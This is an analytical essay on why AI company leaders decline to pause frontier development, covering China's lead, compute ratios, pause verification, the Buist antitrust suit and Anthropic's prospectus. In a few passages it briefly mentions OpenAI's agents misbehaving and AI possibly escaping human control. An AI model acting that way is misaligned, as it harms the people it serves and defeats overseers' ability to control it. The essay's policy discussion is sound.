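In September Amodei wrote that American companies' lead over authoritarian states, mainly China, limits how far America can slow down. If the companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead and Chinese companies keep their present speed. If the Americans drop to three-quarters of full speed, the gap closes by three months a year and disappears after two years. By then American models have reached the level they would have reached in eighteen months at full speed, so the total delay is six months, the same as the original lead. If the Americans slowed more gently, the lead would last longer, but the total delay by the time it disappeared would still be six months.

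Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than a lead of a few months can provide. The rest has to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down too. This is presumably why his essay about slowing down also called for a ban on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and for action against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against Chinese "distillation" of American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

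The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would progress at the same speed whatever American companies did. If they learn partly by distilling American models, slower American progress would give them less to learn from, and American companies could slow down by somewhat more than their lead. Theft would have the opposite effect, because a stolen model could eliminate the lead at once, however fast American companies had progressed.

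President Trump shares this fear of China but wants to keep all of the US lead. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he said that the United States was leading China and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way", and added that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei is willing to use up some of the lead to gain time for safety research, so on his view fear of China justifies developing fast enough to stay ahead, but not at full speed.

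The danger of a Chinese lead also does little to explain why one company would refuse to stop alone. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google DeepMind carried on, the American lead would shrink only by the gap between Anthropic's models and the next best American ones. The danger is a serious objection to all the American companies stopping at once, but a chief executive who refuses to stop alone still needs the argument about rival companies.

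Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Different countries can lead in model benchmarks, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in factories. A higher benchmark score does not win a war, because a country still has to source minerals, build drones, train engineers and move equipment. He argues that a lead's importance depends on the specific gap in capability it creates, such as cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or repair, and on whether that gap would survive the next model release.

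This is a good objection to treating even a small or brief Chinese lead as a catastrophe. It is weaker against someone who expects recursive self-improvement, because a small lead in models might then quickly grow into a large lead in everything else. Amodei thinks that process has started, but he also thinks it could move too fast for people to keep control of the systems. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI in general might escape human control but assumes that China's AI will obediently serve the state. Amodei could reply that either outcome would be bad, so he has to guard against both. That is fair, although the more weight he gives to losing control, the less it matters which country builds such systems first.

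Bauschard also cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, if it believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. On that view, a very large American lead could be dangerous because it might prompt China to act before it was too late. Amodei's plan would carry this risk, since it calls for a longer lead to give America time to slow down.

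### A few months of models, nine times the computing power

Two analyses from late 2026 agree that America's lead in models is short but reach opposite conclusions about what America should do. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a lead in research and development of a few months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says the American lead is nowhere near the "many years of slowdown" that Lifland and his colleagues think are needed.

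The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack puts America's advantage at about nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from ten to one. In a May 2026 paper about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and concluded that America's task was "largely to avoid squandering our advantage".

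Parrack argues that this would let American labs pace themselves without losing their lead. Pacing means running research and development below full speed, for example by capping the computing power used for it, while continuing to sell and use existing models. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Because research does not divide up perfectly among more machines, its speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, so the American lab's research would be only about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The American lab could match its counterpart's speed with a little under 30% of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much computing power for research as its counterpart, it would still be about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow.

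He also considers what happens if the faster research never happens and the two countries' models become equally good. The United States could still run about nine times as many copies as China, in the economy or in the military. If China put half its computing power into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else. That figure assumes that all American research together equals China's. If four American labs each matched China's research separately, it would be 14, which hardly changes the argument.

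Parrack thinks pacing might not slow America down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that. It would also give American labs time to protect themselves against spies. Without that protection, he thinks America's lead "can't be relied on".

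He discusses three ways his argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its computing power while American companies, as competitors, could not. That would narrow the American advantage but not reverse it. The nine-to-one ratio compares the two countries, so if four American labs had equal shares, each would have about 2.25 times as much computing power as all of China and, by the square-root rule, would do research about one and a half times as fast.

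The second is that export controls might fail after America had slowed down. This seems the most serious of the three, because Parrack proposes to rely on the computing advantage once some of the lead in models is gone. Chhabra's testimony implies that this advantage depends on political decisions about who may buy chips, and a later president could change those. If America slowed down and then relaxed its controls, it would give up both advantages.

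The third is that America might misjudge the gap and fall behind by accident. Parrack's point about numbers helps here, since a country with slightly worse models but nine times as many of them would still have some defence. Whether that is enough depends again on recursive self-improvement. If the country with the best model could use it to pull rapidly further ahead, nine times as many copies of an older model might not make up the difference for long.

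Astral Codex Ten reaches a milder version of the same conclusion, arguing that the safety rules campaigners propose might reduce America's advantage by 1% or 2%, which would leave its tenfold lead almost intact. That is a good answer to people who oppose every safety rule because of China, but it does not extend to a pause, which would reduce the lead far more. The article also points out that most people who want a pause want one that binds China too.

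Lifland does not really dispute that America could slow down for a while without falling behind, but he thinks that would not give researchers enough time. He and his colleagues do not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even if AI speeds up the safety research. A domestic slowdown can last only about as long as America's lead over China, so they conclude that America probably needs an agreement with China. They read Amodei as implying that the right choices at home could make the risk very small.

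Parrack and Lifland could both be right. An American lab with computing power to spare can do more safety research each month, but it does not gain more time, because it still has to stay ahead of a China that has not slowed down. The surplus Parrack describes is encouraging if safety research mainly needs more machines and more AI researchers, but much less useful if it mainly needs years of experience with each generation of models.

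Amodei has suggested a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that if this rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right and only American companies had to wait, this measure alone could use up most of a lead of a few months over China.

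Amodei would support a pause once China had joined. Lifland recommends that American companies pause their research first, as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that they are serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate, and would resume only if the talks failed and the Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, they would go as slowly as they could without losing. Because the companies would be giving something up, a pause would convince Beijing more than a written argument would. But the negotiators would have only about as long as the American lead lasts, and a few months is very little time to agree a treaty on a technology that neither side knows how to inspect.

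### How China responded

Chinese officials responded harshly to Amodei's September essay within two days. TechRadar reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI", in remarks Stan found in the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper. The best-known charge, that the essay was a "Cold War script", came from a commentary in the same newspaper. TechRadar changed this to "Cold War tactic" in its headline and attributed it to China as a whole.

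The *Global Times* also interviewed three researchers, whose criticisms were more specific. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while advocating limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and is no longer an ordinary business.

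Xiang's description of the plan is accurate. In November, Amodei restated his third step as international coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Governments often negotiate with countries they are also restricting, so the two aims are compatible. But together they make a pause look very different to Beijing, because America would stay ahead if both countries froze their models tomorrow. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might work, but it would also confirm much of what the *Global Times* said.

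Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, looked beyond official statements and found scepticism about pacing more often than rejection of it. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered this, but the government made no statement. It reacted only in September, to an essay by Amodei that also called for tighter export controls, and it mostly criticised how he had described China. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that Beijing was responding to the attack on the Communist Party rather than to the idea of slowing down. The essay was also far more prominent than the summer statements, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the official criticism barely mentioned pacing, so it is weak evidence that China would refuse to slow down on any terms.

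Sheehan and Zhuang also report that some influential people in Chinese AI policy have privately expressed growing concern about the dangers of frontier models, and interest in pacing as one response. Outsiders cannot easily check private conversations, and Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community is in no way embracing the idea. Other Chinese sceptics doubted that a slowdown was feasible or questioned Amodei's motives, much as American sceptics did.

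Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, has given almost the same reason for carrying on as the American executives. He expects AI to match his programming skills within a year. He wrote in September that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would develop anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates much of his post, which went viral. Liu thinks Anthropic must not win. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. Liu says he stays at DeepSeek because it gives powerful AI away openly and cheaply.

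Liu's post shows that someone in China can sincerely hold the rival-wins argument, with Amodei as the worse developer. The online comments Zhang describes overwhelmingly supported Liu. But Liu is an employee, and DeepSeek has neither endorsed his post nor asked him to remove it, so we can't infer from it what the heads of Chinese companies would do. Zhang also says that political analysts in Beijing tend to explain what American executives do by their financial interests, and have trouble believing that Amodei means what he says about democracy. If so, another statement of principle from Amodei will not persuade them that he would keep to a pause.

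### Checking a pause in another country

Company heads say they could not tell whether China had really stopped. A pause is harder to verify between countries than within one. Congress could require every American company to admit embedded evaluators and punish any that refused. It has no such power over Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, which would admit inspectors only if Beijing agreed, and Beijing could withdraw its agreement at any time.

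The negotiators would first have to decide what to check. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list several possibilities, including what a model can do, how much computing power goes into research, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. Some of these would be much harder to verify than others. Inspectors might notice that a data centre had shut down. But if companies could still run their existing models, as they could under pacing and most proposals for a pause, inspectors would have to work out what a busy data centre was doing. Singer writes that the science of verification is "nascent" and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

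Inspection would also have to work in both directions, which the American discussion tends to overlook. China would want to know that Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models anywhere in the world, so it seems unlikely to give evaluators approved by Beijing an office and a company laptop. An agreement would probably need inspectors whom both governments trusted, or technical tools that could show how much training a company was doing without revealing how. The employees who signed the July statement asked for help developing such tools.

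Amodei also doubts how long a pause would last, and even perfect inspection would not resolve that. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he thinks a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two, but considers a different outcome more realistic. In that outcome, advanced democracies would introduce controls, including export and security measures that constrain China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatened the Communist Party. Neither side would have to trust the other, since each would be acting in its own interest. But China could lift its limits if the party decided that it could control the technology after all.

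Singer gives some support to the idea that China might restrain itself. He thinks Beijing's rejection of pacing in September probably reflected geopolitics more than a permanent position, and that it could change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The foreign ministry sounded different by December. Asked about Amodei's post, its spokeswoman Mao Ning called for "genuine multilateralism" and for a global framework to keep AI "safe, reliable and under control". She did not repeat the charge of fearmongering, although Amodei had given her less to object to this time, and she did not say that China would pause.

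The US and Chinese governments have agreed on one small practical measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up in September, the same month in which Trump rejected pacing because it would help China. Those steps came out of a state visit by President Xi Jinping, and Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Amodei, who had just told CBS that he had "a hawkish position on China", later applauded the hotline in a footnote.

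A hotline would help bring about a pause only indirectly, because it does not limit what anyone may train and a government can choose not to call. Each side would learn something about accidents in the other's labs, and a Chinese incident on the scale of OpenAI's in July might do more to interest the Chinese government in slowing down than anything an American chief executive could write.

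## Is antitrust law a reason for refusing?

An agreement between American AI companies to slow down might raise an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies compete largely by improving their models. If they agreed to improve them more slowly, their customers would get less for their money, much as they would if the companies had agreed to raise prices. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without looking at their effects, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. A court can infer an agreement from what the companies said and did, even if they signed nothing.

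Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that section 1 of the Sherman Act did not allow this defence, and that anyone who thought competition too dangerous for an industry had to ask Congress for an exemption.

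A 1969 case is closer to an AI slowdown. The Justice Department accused the big American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. Slower progress on pollution controls left the air dirtier, whereas the AI companies say that slower progress on capabilities would make people safer. But the carmakers were accused of agreeing not to outdo each other in improving their products, and after the engineers' case a better motive might not help the AI companies much.

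### When leaders began to mention the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act also applied in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all the labs to pause together, but the leaders who refused gave reasons other than antitrust law. Pichai said an effective pause would need governments, but he was talking about getting everyone to join, not about whether joining was legal.

In June 2023, Anthropic responded to a US government consultation on AI accountability and asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law allowed. The request was about joint safety work, and Anthropic did not give it as a reason for refusing to pause. Still, it shows that at least one company was concerned about antitrust long before anybody proposed pacing, which counts against the suspicion that the companies invented the problem in 2026.

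Antitrust law was not prominent in the debate even in the summer of 2026. Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. In its report on his remarks, Axios described the obstacles to slowing down as competition between the labs, the enormous sums invested in AI and the fear of China.

Antitrust became a major part of the argument in September, when company heads were themselves proposing to slow down together. The timing is roughly what one would expect, since a company that does not intend to make an agreement has little need to know whether one would be legal. But the timing also suggests that the law was not what kept the leaders from pausing during the previous three years.

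### From the waiver to the lawsuit

OpenAI asked members of Congress whether AI companies could legally coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* on 14 September. Members of Congress cannot give a company a binding answer to a legal question, but they can change the law, so the approach was probably lobbying as well as an inquiry.

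Amodei had raised the problem publicly two days earlier in his essay on pacing. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between the labs "or at least" enabled them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An antitrust waiver is a government's promise that it will not treat certain cooperation between competitors as an illegal agreement.

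Amodei asked for a waiver that would cover only some conversations. It would not clearly protect a decision made in one of them to train models more slowly. The legal risk grows as his plan proceeds. A company can admit embedded evaluators without agreeing anything with competitors. Competitors in many industries agree on common safety standards, and courts often accept these if they bring real benefits. An agreement to limit how fast products improve is much harder to defend.

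Evaluators could help the labs trust each other by telling each one how fast the others were progressing. This is the best remedy for the leaders' distrust of one another, but it might also add to their legal risk, because competitors who exchange sensitive information, even through an intermediary, can collude more easily. I think this is the best argument for a narrow antitrust waiver, since a joint slowdown is hard to verify without telling the participants something about their rivals.

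A waiver from the US government would not change European law either. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only comparable guidance since then on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Companies that sell their models in Europe would have to judge for themselves whether a joint slowdown was legal there.

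On 14 September, Altman wrote on X that he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. But he thought OpenAI could start providing confidence in its safety before Congress passed a law or anyone granted an antitrust exemption. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI*, took this to mean that OpenAI would start slowing down without an exemption.

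Altman spoke of providing confidence, which is narrower than agreeing on a speed, and the main change he described is one that OpenAI can make alone. The company now writes an explicit safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". Altman also favoured shared industry standards, which would involve other companies. He and Amodei may not have disagreed about the law, since a company can write a safety case without an antitrust waiver and still need one before it accepts a common speed limit.

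The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). If Lehane was right, the three companies were cooperating before Amodei published his essay. The antitrust risk depends on what they were working on. Comparing methods for testing models would probably be harmless, but negotiating release dates is the kind of coordination the Sherman Act is supposed to prevent.

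### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On Friday 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, so that subscribers will get less value. They want a jury trial, an injunction and damages of three times whatever loss they can prove.

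The *Buist* plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the reply to it as the acceptance. Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work is presumably part of the confirmation. Plaintiffs in a case like this often have to look for evidence of a secret deal, but these plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own statements, and cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

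The plaintiffs also use the discussion of a waiver against the companies. They point out that no waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption, and no agency ordered the companies to slow down. They argue that the companies showed they understood the plan as coordination by asking whether the law allowed it, and showed intent by going ahead anyway. Stan reports that this argument appears in the complaint under the heading of consciousness of antitrust risk. By that reasoning, a company that asks for permission out of caution gives plaintiffs evidence that it knew it needed permission.

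*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July staff statement, whose signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs can use this to suggest that the companies had a motive to agree. But the signers were asking the government for help, and American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. The plaintiffs themselves say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

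They object to a "shortcut" in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Like Zuckerberg, Rowley wants each company to answer for its own conduct, although he sounds much more alarmed about the technology.

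One weakness of the case is its account of the acceptance. When Altman wrote that OpenAI "will do the same", he was promising to admit independent evaluators, not to train models more slowly. He also wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace the frontier, but people can agree with an opinion without agreeing to do anything. Musk's "Dario is right" is even more clearly just agreement with an opinion. Hassabis endorsed only a direction, and no longer ran Google DeepMind.

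A court would look at all this together, and some of it is more awkward for the companies than Musk's three words. The plaintiffs allege an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". Altman had similarly described pacing as progress that should be slower than it otherwise could be. He meant slower than is technically possible, not slower than a competitive market would deliver, but there may be little difference when companies are racing each other.

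The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement harmed them. OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, and none of the leaders had said how much he would slow down. If the companies barely changed their training, subscribers would have lost little. The companies' best defence would then be that they had not done what they said was necessary, and it would be embarrassing to argue that in public.

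None of the four companies had responded to the allegations by the day after the suit began. The September coverage, including Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, deals only with the complaint, which is one side's account. Defendants in a case like this usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The *Buist* plaintiffs can also point to the leaders' public replies to one another, but it is doubtful whether those replies amounted to a commitment to slow down.

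### The answers from Washington

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing in September that "there is no world" in which he would support an antitrust exemption for the companies. He called them "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" and argued that they could use an exemption to collude and stifle competition, Huamani reports. Hawley is only one senator, but Republicans had largely followed Trump in rejecting new regulation, so the companies could not expect much help from them.

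The companies also approached federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes their request for a broad exemption from antitrust liability to coordinate a slowdown. In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the companies of seeking help against their rivals in the name of safety.

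Trump had described their motives very differently in September, when he wondered why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". That does not strictly contradict his later complaint about protecting the companies from competition, because the September remark was about regulation and the later one was about an exemption. A company might well fear strict rules and welcome permission to cooperate.

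The companies' request had apparently grown as well. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would cover the slowdown itself. The companies may have asked for more in private, or the officials they approached may have understood the request more broadly than the companies did. The difference matters because a cartel would find an exemption for limiting how fast everyone improves their products far more useful than one for discussing how to contain a dangerous model.

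A friendlier administration could not have removed the risk by promising not to enforce the law, because the Justice Department's promise not to sue does not bind private citizens such as the *Buist* plaintiffs. Altman's discussions with White House officials in July would also give OpenAI little protection, even if those officials were sympathetic. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The AI companies would need an act of Congress for reliable protection against lawsuits by subscribers.

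### Is the request a ruse?

Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a way to organise safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington", so they evidently think the companies can start talking without an exemption.

OpenAI's conduct gives this charge some support. Altman said that work could begin without an exemption, and by Lehane's account OpenAI had already been cooperating with two of its main competitors for weeks, so the law had not prevented that cooperation. The companies would also have reason to want an exemption even if AI were perfectly safe, because each spends heavily to keep up with the others. If they could legally agree to go more slowly, they could all spend less without losing ground.

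In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether anyone should let the AI industry police itself. He thinks Amodei is right that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that the leading companies design for themselves may leave them in the lead. Karpf's argument applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere executive can also design rules that happen to suit his company.

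However, subscribers did sue within a week, on 18 September, and they quoted the executives' words about the waiver. The lawsuit shows that a safety proposal can prompt an antitrust case. It doesn't establish that the proposal was illegal, but being sued is expensive even for a company that wins. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and question executives under oath about their talks with competitors. A company's lawyers would be right to warn about that, even if they thought the plaintiffs were likely to lose.

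The word "ruse" could mean that the companies are using the law as an excuse for not slowing down. Altman's statement counts against this, since an executive looking for an excuse would have said that OpenAI could do nothing until Congress acted. The word could also mean that the companies are using safety as an excuse to escape the law. This second charge is harder to dismiss. I think it is unfair to the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, which would protect very little that is profitable. It is more reasonable when applied to a broad exemption, particularly one without a time limit or an outside body to decide whether each agreement served safety.

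The companies could avoid much of the antitrust problem by asking the government to impose a slowdown. If a statute limited how fast every developer could go, each company would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with its competitors. The federal law that Amodei outlined in November would therefore protect the companies from antitrust liability more securely than the waiver he requested in September. But the federal government had already been unreceptive to the waiver, which was a much smaller request.

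### What the law can explain

Antitrust law gives no company a reason to refuse to pause on its own. Felstead points out that a lab halting its own training has made no agreement, and even the people suing the companies accept this. Anthropic needed no antitrust exemption for the delays it imposed on itself in November. When Kaplan defended giving up the promise to pause alone, he relied on the argument about rivals, which antitrust law could not have strengthened.

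Antitrust law has more to do with a joint pause than a unilateral one, and it may even discourage leaders from offering a joint pause. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had told analysts on a conference call the terms on which the company would stop undercutting its only major rival. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted. The head of an AI company who says publicly that he would pause if his competitors did could worry about a similar accusation. The law therefore makes a conditional offer riskier than an unconditional pause. This is unfortunate because leaders who fear their rivals are most willing to make a conditional offer.

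Antitrust risk could explain some of the leaders' vague language, but it has not stopped them from speaking. Anthropic made a conditional offer in June, and Hassabis had come close to making one at Davos.

Antitrust law also does not explain why Zuckerberg and Huang refuse. They think a joint slowdown is unnecessary, and an exemption would not change their minds. The lawsuit may give Zuckerberg another reason to stay out of one, since Meta is not a defendant. Lifland quotes in full the reasons Amodei gave in November for opposing a pause, and antitrust law is not among them. In December, Amodei set out his conditions for a global pause and did not include permission from Congress. A pause that governments agreed on and wrote into law would largely avoid the antitrust problem.

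Antitrust law adds legal risk to any agreement between leaders who want to slow down together, and how much that risk should deter them depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If ten million subscribers each proved a loss of $10, the companies would owe $300 million, because antitrust damages are tripled. That is far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a single swarm of agents. Breaking section 1 can also be a crime, with prison sentences of up to ten years, though the Justice Department usually reserves prosecution for price-fixing and similar cartels. An executive who expected a catastrophe within a year might reasonably decide to slow down with rivals and defend the decision in court afterwards.

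Most executives would prefer not to test whether antitrust law allows companies to pause together, and the public has some reason to be glad that they don't break competition law lightly. But a leader who says he can't stop alone because of his rivals, and can't stop with them because of antitrust law, is describing a problem that legislation could solve. If both reasons are sincere, he should want Congress to restrain his own company along with the others.

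## Do leaders admit that money is a reason?

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote bluntly about the financial pull on AI development. He said AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called this "the trap", because a prize that large makes it very hard for human civilisation to restrain AI at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the passage as his bleakest. Amodei also ranked AI companies as a danger in their own right, just after authoritarian governments, and admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" to write this as the head of one.

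Amodei was writing about everybody, though, and did not say that Anthropic keeps training because it would lose customers if it stopped. Quartz agreed with him about the trap but remarked that he is "also standing in it, collecting revenue". Elsewhere in the essay, he warns that government intervention can "destroy economic value", but he means value to the whole economy, not Anthropic's income.

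Anthropic came closer to speaking for itself that month in the constitution for its Claude models. It acknowledged that commercial success brings competitive pressure, and that it would have serious incentives to keep that success even if its mission required giving it up. But Anthropic was describing a temptation it meant to resist, not giving a reason for refusing to pause.

In September Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" and so make AI more dangerous. In the same essay he wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". He was using commercial incentives to explain the industry's behavior, and presenting his own company as trying to resist them. Altman came closer to talking about his own company when he said that safety measures have significant costs, because OpenAI would bear some of them. But he didn't specify whether he meant money,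 time or computing power, and he said the costs were worth it.

Employees have been more direct. Samuel Marks named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building, and the July staff statement mentioned the pressure not to slow down alone.

The leaders' reticence in September has an innocent explanation. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share offering to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Its brief notice cited the securities rule that allowed it to publish even that much. American law restricts what a company may say publicly before it sells shares, to stop it from drumming up demand. Amodei therefore had a legal reason to avoid discussing revenue from June, but this can't explain his reticence in earlier years.

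### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, on 26 October. Investors can sue if a prospectus contains an important falsehood or omits an important fact, so executives have more reason to be accurate in it than in an essay. But lawyers also protect a company by listing whatever might go wrong. A warning in the risk factors section is therefore good evidence that somebody at Anthropic had thought of a danger, but weak evidence that anyone there considered it likely.

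Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It added that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the corresponding safety measures. The filing's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

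Anthropic also warned that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports this warning and the delay, which Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus. Anthropic's directors must weigh the public benefit and the people its conduct affects alongside its shareholders' interests, and the company cautioned that this could reduce the value of its shares.

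That is much closer to "we would lose money" than a general remark about commercial incentives is. But Anthropic was warning investors that it might be careful even if that cost them money, and did not say that the cost would stop it from being careful.

Anthropic also makes the argument about rivals in its prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", another name for recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The harm from falling behind is therefore to the business, whereas in its Responsible Scaling Policy Anthropic argued that falling behind careless developers could make the world less safe. Both can be true, and a company that believed both would have two sufficient reasons for refusing to stop alone.

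The passage on closing the loop is hard to reconcile with the September essay, in which Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". If Mowshowitz is right about the plan, forgoing recursive self-improvement would mean giving up the core of Anthropic's business. Amodei could reply that he wants to close the loop slowly and with safeguards, and the law he proposed in November against full recursive self-improvement would restrain his rivals as well. Without such a law, however, the plan in the prospectus gives Anthropic a commercial reason to do what he says worries him most.

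Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it would sound as much like a normal company as possible. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, was more struck that the warning appears at all. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people within the company share this concern. Few companies have told investors anything like it. But Amodei had argued in September that the danger required the whole industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, investors learned that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow frontier development by itself.

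Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic treats job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes as risks to Anthropic. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the risks to everyone else. He describes the filing accurately, but the purpose of a prospectus is to inform investors of the risks to them, so its focus on shareholders is weak evidence of what Amodei cares about.

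One of the risks he picks out may help explain why leaders rarely discuss money in public. Anthropic warned that its own statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". If a chief executive said he was carrying on with something dangerous because stopping would cost too much, a future plaintiff could quote that against the company.

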